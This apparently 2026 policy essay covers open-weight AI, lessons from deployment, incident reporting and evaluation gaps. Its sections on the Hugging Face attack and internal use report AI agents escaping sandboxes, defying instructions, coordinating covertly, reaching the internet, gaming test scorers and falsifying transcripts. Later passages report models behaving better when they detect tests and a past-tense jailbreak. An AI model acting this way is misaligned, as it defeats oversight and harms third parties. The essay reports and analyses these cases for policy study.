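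Opponents of restrictions often argue that a ban is unenforceable because published weights spread around the world in minutes. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* compares this to the argument that gun control disarms only the law-abiding, and argues that safety reviews mean little if a developer can publish a model that fails one. The takedowns partly support both sides. Removing a model from one site didn't make it disappear, but most people still got their copies from a few large sites, so rules for those sites would probably affect casual users. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) likewise argues that export controls can help only at the right chokepoints. The most effective time to act is before the developer publishes the model.

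### A model that nobody can switch off

The difficulty of recalling open-weight models worries governments but attracts many customers. The American export order of June 2026 showed Anthropic's foreign customers that Washington could take away a model they were paying for. According to an article on Lawfare, a national security website, the Japanese developer Sakana responded by advertising a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir responded by advising customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

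Open weights can also reduce dependence on a few vendors in normal times. Many companies can run the same model, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that competition among them pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) notes that Canada's national AI strategy treats open-source AI as a way to avoid depending on a small number of proprietary systems.

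Customers can keep an open-weight model forever, but they still need the developer to publish the next one, as well as chips, data centres and people who can run it. Another Lawfare article argues that China is using open weights much as it once used subsidised telecoms equipment. Developing countries get the model almost free, then need the more expensive technology around it, which Chinese companies are ready to sell. The article doesn't measure how many countries have become dependent, and a customer can run a Chinese model on an American cloud. Still, open weights reduce dependence on a model's vendor much more than they reduce dependence on the suppliers of chips and data centres.

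### Policy in 2026

Chinese developers now lead in open weights, and many engineers who want a model they can modify start with Alibaba's Qwen or with DeepSeek. The Manhattan Institute attributes this partly to American companies' open releases being occasional and hard to plan around. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the best American models, and American officials reportedly considered banning companies from using Chinese open-weight models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Beijing was also considering limits on exports of Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. If it imposed them, foreign users could keep the models they had already downloaded but might not get later ones.

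The industry organised quickly against American restrictions. Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open weights to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI were among the signatories, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline. Each company's position suits its business, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

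The disagreement is narrower than it appears from the signatures. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has never wanted a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He most fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military domination or repression, which it could do without publishing the weights.

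Meta, which used to publish its leading models, now keeps the most advanced ones closed. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, under a permissive licence. It later published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a larger model for programming and software agents, but not those of its more advanced Muse Wonder. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, gave security and performance as the reasons for generally keeping the best technology closed. The EU's AI Act also distinguishes between models by capability, exempting open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

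Casper and colleagues recommend experimenting with staged releases, in which some users get limited access before the developer publishes the weights. The Manhattan Institute wants American developers to publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations, in return for legal permission to cooperate on security. But a developer learns little about what people will do with a modified copy from how customers use a hosted model with its safeguards on. It would still have to test the worst case before publishing each new generation.

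## What deployed systems have taught regulators, and how fast

OpenAI released GPT-2, an open-weight language model, in stages in 2019. The full model could write several plausible paragraphs, and OpenAI feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text, so it published only a small version when it announced the model in February. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The company now regards this as "outsized caution", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objects that the gradual release was already iterative deployment. The lack of strong evidence of misuse doesn't show who is right, since GPT-2 may have been harmless all along, or the delay may have helped.

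### The claim and its four links

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023, argues that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to experience the benefits and downsides of AI and "to put regulation in place". It says that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made planning without experience very difficult. OpenAI hoped that releasing weaker systems first would mean society rarely had only one chance to get a powerful system right. It also said it would significantly change its plans if the dangers of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits.

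In July 2026 OpenAI gave a detailed example of such a lesson. Staff were testing a model that can work alone for very long periods, and told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat. The test's own instructions said to post them on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up. Many of the new model's individual steps looked acceptable, so OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed some earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor.

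The 2023 argument was about society learning from AI, whereas in the 2026 example a company learns from its own staff's use. For regulators to learn as well, four conditions must hold: a harm must show up in use, somebody must record it, the record must reach regulators, and they must be able to act before the harm grows or another model replaces the one they studied.

### Harms that users could see

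On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively. Users posted examples almost at once, and on 28 April the company began restoring the previous version. It soon explained that it had not tested specifically for flattery before release. Some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but good results from other tests and a small trial with users had outweighed their doubts.

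The episode lasted three days, and OpenAI didn't need a regulator to end it. But the problem was unusually easy to notice and fix, because the flattery appeared in ordinary conversations, anyone could recognise it, and the company could reverse the update for everybody at once.

Regulators took much longer to deal with companion chatbots, which play a friend, romantic partner or fictional character. Character.ai opened its service to the public in September 2022. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika, another companion chatbot, partly because it had no age check and posed risks to children. So within five months of Character.ai's launch, a government had evidence that companion chatbots could put children at risk, but the evidence concerned a different product and the resulting order applied to one company in one country.

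A 14-year-old Florida boy who heavily used Character.ai died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, and other families followed. California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human and should take a break.

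That same month, Google and Character.ai agreed to settle Garcia's lawsuit, Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* reports. A settlement can help a family, but it means no jury will decide whether the chatbot caused the death, and the public may never see evidence a trial would have brought out.

More than three years passed between Character.ai's launch and California's law, long enough for developers to replace their models several times. The law was still useful because the danger comes largely from how companies design these products and who uses them. Slow learning by regulators therefore matters less when a harm persists from one model to the next, although children were exposed to the harm in the meantime.

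### An attack that began in testing

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came from a test at OpenAI, not from public use. The company was using ExploitGym to test whether its models could exploit software flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to 12 May. During a training run, an agent couldn't get a file it needed, so it left a note on an internal server that supplied software packages, asking other agents for the file. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but other agents found the note and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had also used the server to reach the internet.

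OpenAI also published a technical report, which shows how much its staff had noticed. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server to communicate, but on-call staff advised the responders that they didn't need to stop it. The agents' activity crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI removed credentials, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day the agents had found another way onto the internet, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

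OpenAI had evidence of agents escaping their restrictions about six weeks before the attack, and another warning two weeks before. Someone had recorded the problem, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand its significance. The company accepts that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI found its connection to the attack on 20 July, the day it published its post about learning from internal use, and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately left the safeguards described in that post switched off during the hacking test. So the company had learned to contain one model better but hadn't applied the lesson in a test that gave another model more dangerous freedom.

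The later investigations did produce useful knowledge. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198. Some were impossible because the flaw an agent was supposed to exploit couldn't be exploited. Agents that rarely gave up had a strong reason to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. The company already had data showing warning signs before the attack, but didn't analyse it closely enough until afterwards.

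### Who gets to investigate

Outsiders learned much more when OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spend six days investigating at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

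OpenAI limited the investigation to events from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first warnings in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how the company had conducted its own inquiry or what it planned to change. OpenAI could also remove information that wasn't already public, although the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They admit that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting decisions.

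Some agents had also learned to falsify their records. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent had disguised one command as another at least once. All the examples they saw were small, but a regulator who relies on a developer's logs may need to check whether an AI system has altered them.

People outside OpenAI uncovered another incident without its help. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a message board. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). They could count them because the agents had left traces on a public website. The story reached the press on 4 September.

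In June an OpenAI agent also got access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it from a report in September, two to four months later.

### How long each case took

The times in the table run from the date or month in the second column.

| Case | Began | First known evidence | Disclosure | Binding response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
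| GPT-4o's flattery | 25 April 2025, when OpenAI finished the update | Users' complaints, within 3 days | OpenAI's withdrawal, from day 3 | None before the withdrawal |
| Companion chatbots and minors | September 2022, when Character.ai opened | Italian action against Replika, after 5 months | Garcia's lawsuit, after 25 months | SB 243 in force, after 39 months |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 12 May 2026, when an agent left the first note | OpenAI team's observation, after about 2 weeks | Hugging Face after 65 days, OpenAI after 70 | California still at the stage of recommendations after 190 days |
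| German wiki | 11 May 2026 | No public date for OpenAI's first knowledge | Press reports, after 116 days | An existing EU duty to report serious incidents |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 2026 | No public date | Report to the government, after 2–4 months | None known |

These few cases provide some of the detection times that the economic models need. They probably make detection look faster than it is, because the table leaves out harms that nobody has noticed yet. The dates also measure different things, since the agents' first note did no damage by itself and the earliest evidence about companion chatbots came from a rival product.

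Developers often release their next model before investigators have finished studying the last one. OpenAI and METR published their findings on 26 August, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra eight days later. METR wants independent investigators to find the root causes of such incidents and to check whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A four-month investigation would last longer than two typical leads at the top of the model rankings combined. Its findings could still help if the next model had the same weakness, which is plausible when a developer reuses its training methods and infrastructure.

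### Common failures and rare ones

Wide use tends to expose failures too rare to show up in tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives seriously dangerous advice in one conversation in a million. A developer that tests 10,000 conversations has about a 1 percent chance of seeing this even once. If the public has 100 million conversations a day, it will happen about 100 times daily.

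Somebody still has to identify those 100 conversations among the rest. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery because it was common and they could compare examples. A child may keep conversations with a companion chatbot private, and parents may discover them only after serious harm has occurred. Suicide also has many causes, so even a complete record may not show what the chatbot contributed.

Milder failures will, with luck, come before the most severe harms. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and the agents' behaviour in May was a milder warning of that attack. Recording small incidents and near misses is therefore valuable, but people also have to understand that a small failure points to a larger one, which OpenAI's responders failed to do in June.

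### What public use can't show

A developer's staff use each model before the public does, often in a more capable form and with fewer safeguards. After the attack, OpenAI found that running a model with the ordinary ChatGPT instructions and software could reduce its tendency to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. A public release might therefore have shown little of the behaviour that caused the attack.

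In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect the gap between internal and public models to grow, particularly if developers keep their most dangerous models for themselves and use them to speed up research. Companies would then know more and more about frontier AI that governments didn't, so the state would still face the information problem even after developers had solved it.

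Company disclosures also don't show how common these incidents are. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed cases in which AI systems got into other organisations' systems. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have better controls, may have noticed fewer incidents, or may have kept quiet.

### What mandatory reporting has produced

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is supposed to give the state some of this information. Since January 2026, developers have had to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. But an official from the office told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

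The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count. Laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes the exclusion to cover OpenAI's test. Arnold and Llerena are less sure, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. They wrote in July, when nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's report later showed that some had falsified their transcripts, which strengthens the argument that the law applied. But the official had given the state's view 16 days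 before that report came out. Anyone arguing that the law applied would also still have to show that the incident revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

California's law has a design weakness. A government wants incident reports partly to find out whether a model deceived its developer or whether a risk has grown, but California requires a report only after the developer has answered those questions itself. Even then, the law requires little more than the date and a short description.

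A spokesperson for the emergency office defended the narrow scope, telling Mission Local that SB 53 wasn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable, since thousands of trivial reports could hide the important ones. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report incidents that are unexpected, reveal advanced dangerous abilities or show that safeguards failed, even if nobody was hurt. For less urgent events, they suggest periodic reports, which would cost less and let staff deal with emergencies first.

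Nobody outside the state government can tell how many reports developers have filed under SB 53, because the filings are confidential. Developers also confidentially submit summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state must limit access to reports about internal use to staff who need them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. From 2027 the emergency office must give the legislature and governor an anonymised annual summary, which should at least show whether it has received anything.

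The European Union has made slightly more information public. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed a report about the German wiki, but wouldn't say when, so outsiders can't tell whether the Commission first learned of the incident from that report or from the researchers and journalists. OpenAI also plans to develop its own standards for when and how to report such events, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad* (2026).

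The Commission said that OpenAI had been in contact about another incident, known as "RubyGems", but hadn't filed a formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported.

Lawyers and journalists also disagree about whether the duty covered the Hugging Face attack. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it did, but that future incidents may escape it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises New York Times reporting that it was unclear whether the duty applied, because the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model's release in Europe. The attack involved both the prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, so the Act may apply more easily to this case than to one involving only an internal model.

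The Commission couldn't fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August, three weeks after the attack. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models already on the market. The requests are legally binding, and the Commission can follow up with its own evaluation of a model. It can therefore learn things that developers haven't volunteered, though its AI safety unit has only about 40 people.

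California may widen SB 53, its AI safety law. In August, OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to cover monitoring of models during training and evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November, the state recommended safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and new ways to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). These were proposals for legislation and did not yet bind developers.

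### Would withholding models teach less?

Developers reply that everyone would learn less about the dangers if they kept their models from the public. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. GPT-4o's flattery supports this argument, since OpenAI's tests had looked good and users found the problem within days. Outsiders have also discovered things that a developer might have missed or kept to itself.

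But a company can learn from use without releasing a model to everyone. In the one-in-a-million example, a launch limited to 1 percent of conversations would still produce about one dangerous answer a day. If reviewers could recognise such an answer, they would almost certainly find the problem within a week, after about seven dangerous answers instead of the 700 a full launch would produce. A limited launch is less useful for learning about slow effects, such as a child's growing attachment to a companion chatbot.

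The reply also assumes that withholding a model keeps it from being used. The prototype behind the Hugging Face attack harmed another company even though OpenAI had not released it to the public. OpenAI could study the attack in detail, while everyone else depended on what OpenAI chose to disclose and on the evidence Hugging Face had collected. Withholding a model from the public can therefore limit what governments learn much more than it limits what the developer learns.

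Closing that gap would require some access to models while companies are still training and testing them. OpenAI now says that transparency about particular incidents is "necessary, but not sufficient", and that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are developing inside companies. METR's six days at OpenAI were an early version of this access, but OpenAI decided whether they happened, when they started and which dates they covered.

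## What tests and expert surveys leave unknown while use grows

Early access to models helps investigators only if they can test those models reliably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

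This differs slightly from Collingridge's dilemma. Here a bad rule becomes entrenched rather than the technology, and the drawback of waiting is the harm that happens in the meantime. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned only that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", in a passage that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes. The 2026 edition adds that they might do harm.

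Klenk's fear that both of Collingridge's problems occur at once needs a further argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. Each capability generation makes some of the evidence about earlier models obsolete.
2. Dependence carries over from one generation to the next, so it keeps growing.
3. Change therefore becomes expensive before people know enough to decide what to change.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises alone, because it also depends on how fast people learn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government needs 100 units of knowledge to deal sensibly with some harm, and that dependence makes change too expensive after five generations of models. If research adds *a* units per generation, and a fraction *r* of earlier knowledge still applies to the next generation, knowledge levels off at *a*/(1 − *r*).

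| New knowledge per generation | Share that still applies to the next | When knowledge reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | Never, because it levels off at 40 |
| 20 | 90% | After 7 generations, two too late |
| 30 | 90% | After 4 generations, in time |

If half of what people know about AI goes out of date with each generation of models, they never learn enough. If only a tenth does, more research can determine whether they learn in time. So it matters how quickly evidence about AI goes out of date, and whether this happens to evidence about harms from the uses people increasingly depend on.

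### What a test score leaves out

Models often perform differently in tests and in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the evaluation gap and gives three reasons for it. First, many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) don't measure the ability they are supposed to measure, since a model can sometimes reach the right answer in a multiple-choice test by a shortcut. Second, good scores don't guarantee good behaviour in use. When researchers trained language models to sound warmer, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Third, testers can't try everything. Researchers have got past some safeguards by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

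Tests can also understate a model's abilities. Outsiders who gave some models better scaffolding reportedly got more hacking ability out of them than pre-release testing had found.

Research on biological weapons shows how hard it is to estimate risk from a test score. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon. Researchers can't check this by asking novices to make one, so they test them on harmless tasks that require similar skills.

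Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of this sort in February 2026. They had 153 novices attempt laboratory work, some with help from AI models and some with only the internet. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the core task, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the other group. With so few successes, a standard approximation puts the AI group's true success rate anywhere from about a fifth of the other group's to nearly three times as high. The trial is good evidence that the models didn't make most novices competent, but it can't rule out a substantial increase in the small number who succeed, who are the people who matter most for weapons risk.

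A larger trial would give a clearer answer. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part. But a trial that size takes time to organise, and the mid-2025 models in this one were already more than half a year old when the results appeared. Researchers don't seem to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Most earlier studies found little or no effect, but they were also small, and the models improved soon afterwards.

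### Tasks too long to measure

METR's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI model completes half the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* used evidence published before December 2025, when the best figure for software tasks was just over two hours. In May 2026 METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

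A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, and measuring it requires enough tasks that the model fails. If the model completes nearly all the long tasks, its true horizon could be 20 hours or 200, and one lucky success can change the estimate a lot. METR can add longer tasks, but they are expensive to make. Timing one skilled person on a 200-hour task would take five working weeks, and a reliable test needs many tasks.

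Despite this ceiling, researchers know that the newest models can do long software tasks that earlier ones couldn't. But they can't tell from METR's measure whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, which a government would want to know when deciding how long it could safely wait.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can also distort a test by recognising it. Experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, show that models misbehave less when they classify a situation as a test. The two organisations also looked for signs of this recognition in a model's written reasoning. The rate of such signs rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during one training run.

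Suppose a model misbehaves 10 percent of the time when it thinks a situation is real and 2 percent of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2 percent of tests, testers will measure misbehaviour at about 9.8 percent. If it recognises 20.6 percent, they will measure 8.4 percent, and at 90 percent only 2.8 percent, although the model's behaviour in real use hasn't changed. In this example, the increase in awareness that Apollo and OpenAI found would distort the result only moderately, but a few more increases like it could make a dangerous model look safe. A model can also recognise a test without writing that down, so checking its written reasoning may miss some cases.

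These examples suggest that some findings about AI stay valid longer than others. A finding that models can't do something dangerous may be out of date within months. A finding that they can do it usually lasts, because later models tend to keep the abilities of earlier ones. The first premise of the argument is therefore partly true. Governments can gain lasting knowledge that a danger exists, but they have to check again with each generation of models whether a danger is still absent.

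### What forecasters disagree about

Experts disagree about how much time there is for learning. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050, or 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. Together, the experts' two medians imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050.

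The AI Futures Project's central estimates fall around the end of this decade, but they are for an AI that could replace all the human programmers at a leading AI company, which is a narrower milestone than AGI. Someone could consistently expect such an AI in 2030 and AGI in 2050, since an AI that excels at programming may still be poor at legal work. The different definitions explain only part of the gap between the forecasts. The AI Futures Project also expects automated programming to speed up AI research so much that broader abilities follow quickly, and many of the institute's experts evidently don't expect this.

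If two groups give very different dates for the same event, at least one of them is badly wrong, so a government shouldn't plan around a single date. One group may still have the better argument. The institute itself thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, which is a reason to give its later dates less weight, though benchmarks are a poor guide to when AI can do a whole job. Even if the groups agreed on a date, it could be wrong, because a whole field can make the same mistake.

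Two forecasters can disagree by 20 years about when AGI will arrive and still agree about what companion chatbots do to lonely teenagers. But the timing of AI progress affects how quickly evidence about harms goes out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD, which range from stagnation to accelerating progress. Researchers would have time to finish their studies before the models changed if progress stagnated, but even much faster research might not keep up if progress accelerated.

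### Which harms people understand better

Knowledge has improved a good deal for some harms and very little for others. The table below draws mostly on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and adds the results of the biology trial and the 2026 incidents.

| Harm | What people have learned | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images | Many documented cases | How common and how severe the harm is |
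| Hacking | Models find real flaws, and criminals and state-linked groups use them | Whether attackers or defenders gain more |
| Biological weapons | Mid-2025 models gave novices no clear help with the core task in one trial | Whether newer models would |
| Jobs | No effect on total employment by late 2025, but signs of weaker demand for junior workers in some occupations | How large the effect will become |
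| Thinking and skills | Early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking | Whether the change lasts |
| Loss of control | Agents can escape test environments and work together | How often tests miss such behaviour |

Hacking is the clearest case of people learning about a danger from AI. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and tests and real attacks have since shown that the danger is serious. This knowledge is still current, though people may be too slow to act on it.

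Evidence about AI and biological weapons goes out of date quickly, but almost no legitimate business relies on a chatbot explaining how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Developers of closed models have already added filters without losing most of their customers, though the filters can hinder genuine medical research. The information problem is severe here, but the power problem is fairly mild until somebody publishes the weights of a dangerous model.

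Hundreds of millions of people use AI. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) points out that AI is influencing all kinds of human decisions and that nobody knows the long-term effect. One possible effect on people's thinking is that they lose skills because they delegate too much. This harm would take years to develop, so knowledge about it would arrive slowly. But people's habits carry over from one model to the next, so a study of one model may still apply to its successors.

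Users may not notice such effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which experienced programmers believed AI was making them faster on complex tasks when it was slowing them down by 19 percent. Those AI tools are now old, so the 19 percent figure may no longer hold, but the finding that people can misjudge their own results is more likely to last.

The argument that both problems hold at once can therefore go wrong by combining outdated evidence about one harm with growing dependence behind another. It is most convincing where both problems affect the same harm, and errors in widely shared models are a good candidate. A few models support applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can spread to many organisations at once. Some faults appear only in use, as they did in the models that researchers had made warmer. A new version may remove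 old faults and introduce others, and fixing a model after deployment disrupts the organisations that rely on it. Nobody has measured how quickly knowledge of these faults becomes outdated, so this remains a plausible but unproven case of Klenk's worry.

### Is the ignorance a choice?

Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, argue for a standardised, independently verified system to track AI's harms. Their proposal challenges the view that knowledge of AI must always come too late. If governments don't know what AI is doing partly because nobody is required to measure it, they could learn more without slowing AI down.

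One basic piece of missing information is the number of opportunities for harm. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, explains that a count of harmful incidents means little without it. Suppose reports of dangerous medical advice double from 100 to 200 while the number of medical conversations rises from 10 million to 40 million. The rate has halved, from 10 to 5 reports per million conversations. A government that saw only the number of reports might conclude that the models were getting worse.

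Regulators can calculate rates of harm for self-driving cars, because companies must report crashes and there are good records of the miles driven, but they can't do this for automated hiring. Santoro cites a Harvard Business School report that 99 percent of Fortune 500 companies use software to manage job applications, and that over 90 percent of employers with such software rely on it for the first selection. Yet nobody knows how many individual decisions AI influences, because employers don't have to disclose it. Much of this software is simpler than frontier AI, but its use shows that people can depend on a technology for years without knowing its rate of harm. For hiring, a reporting rule could supply most of the missing information.

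Developers also keep a lot of information private. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers compile, scores companies on 100 questions about how they build their models and what happens after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM got 95 and xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The researchers changed some of the questions and added new companies, so the fall doesn't mean that every company became more secretive. But the range of scores supports Esmer and Ozel's position, because if IBM can answer nearly all the questions, other companies could probably answer many more than they do.

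O'Reilly's *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* compares disclosure about AI to financial accounting. Regulators could hardly supervise companies if each reported its finances differently, and AI developers likewise need common measures. The analogy is useful, but accountants mostly agree on how to measure revenue, and nobody has an equally settled way to measure manipulation or emotional dependence. Harvard's Ash Center also warns that even simple disclosure rules have often failed to reduce risks to the public.

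Any standard measure can lose its value once developers train models to score well on it. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly objects that the measurements belong to the same system as the models and that models learn to "perform for the test". *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) compares this to Volkswagen designing cars to meet emissions limits only while regulators were testing them. It recommends that outside investigators search creatively for unknown problems as well as run standard tests, and that models undergo at least six months of outside scrutiny before release. That is much longer than most models now stay in the lead.

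Investigators also need money and independence. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reports that the law scholar Kevin Frazier warned at a panel that only people with enough computing power would be able to do the research that holds developers to account. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* adds that independence is of little use if a company can stop an evaluator from publishing an embarrassing result. It proposes letting companies correct factual errors and having an independent security expert decide which details are too dangerous to publish.

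Disclosure and counting can give governments information that developers already have or that somebody could easily record, but they help much less with failures that nobody has thought to look for. The *International AI Safety Report* found in 2025 that there was no practical way to estimate, even approximately, the risk of unforeseen failures in large general-purpose systems. The 2026 report still found that developers couldn't give reliable numerical assurances that a model would avoid particular harmful behaviours. Requiring companies to publish their risk estimates would not make those estimates reliable.

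Slow social harms fall somewhere in between. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit, argues that firm evidence about social media came too late for a generation that had already grown up with it, and wants researchers to measure AI's psychological effects now. Starting early would give researchers a record of people's skills and relationships from before AI use became almost universal, which they couldn't collect later. They would still have to wait for effects that take ten years to appear.

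OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in November 2026 and proposed common limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. The limits could depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Such limits would address the argument's first premise directly, since researchers could study one generation of models properly before the next replaced it. Pachocki didn't specify the first limit or a starting date. Perplexity is easy to measure, but developers would also need a reliable way to show that they had reached the milestone, even with models that recognise when they are being tested.

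## The early-window argument in the case for frontier AI laws

Pachocki's limits would be voluntary unless governments enforced them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws for frontier AI, but none requires developers to wait until they understand their models better. Supporters of such laws often say that governments must act early, a claim that can mean several things.

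One argument for acting early is that rules that are easy to adopt now will become difficult or politically impossible to adopt as the industry grows. Another is that governments need information, experts and legal powers before a crisis, and these take years to build. A third is that governments have to prevent harms that nobody could undo.

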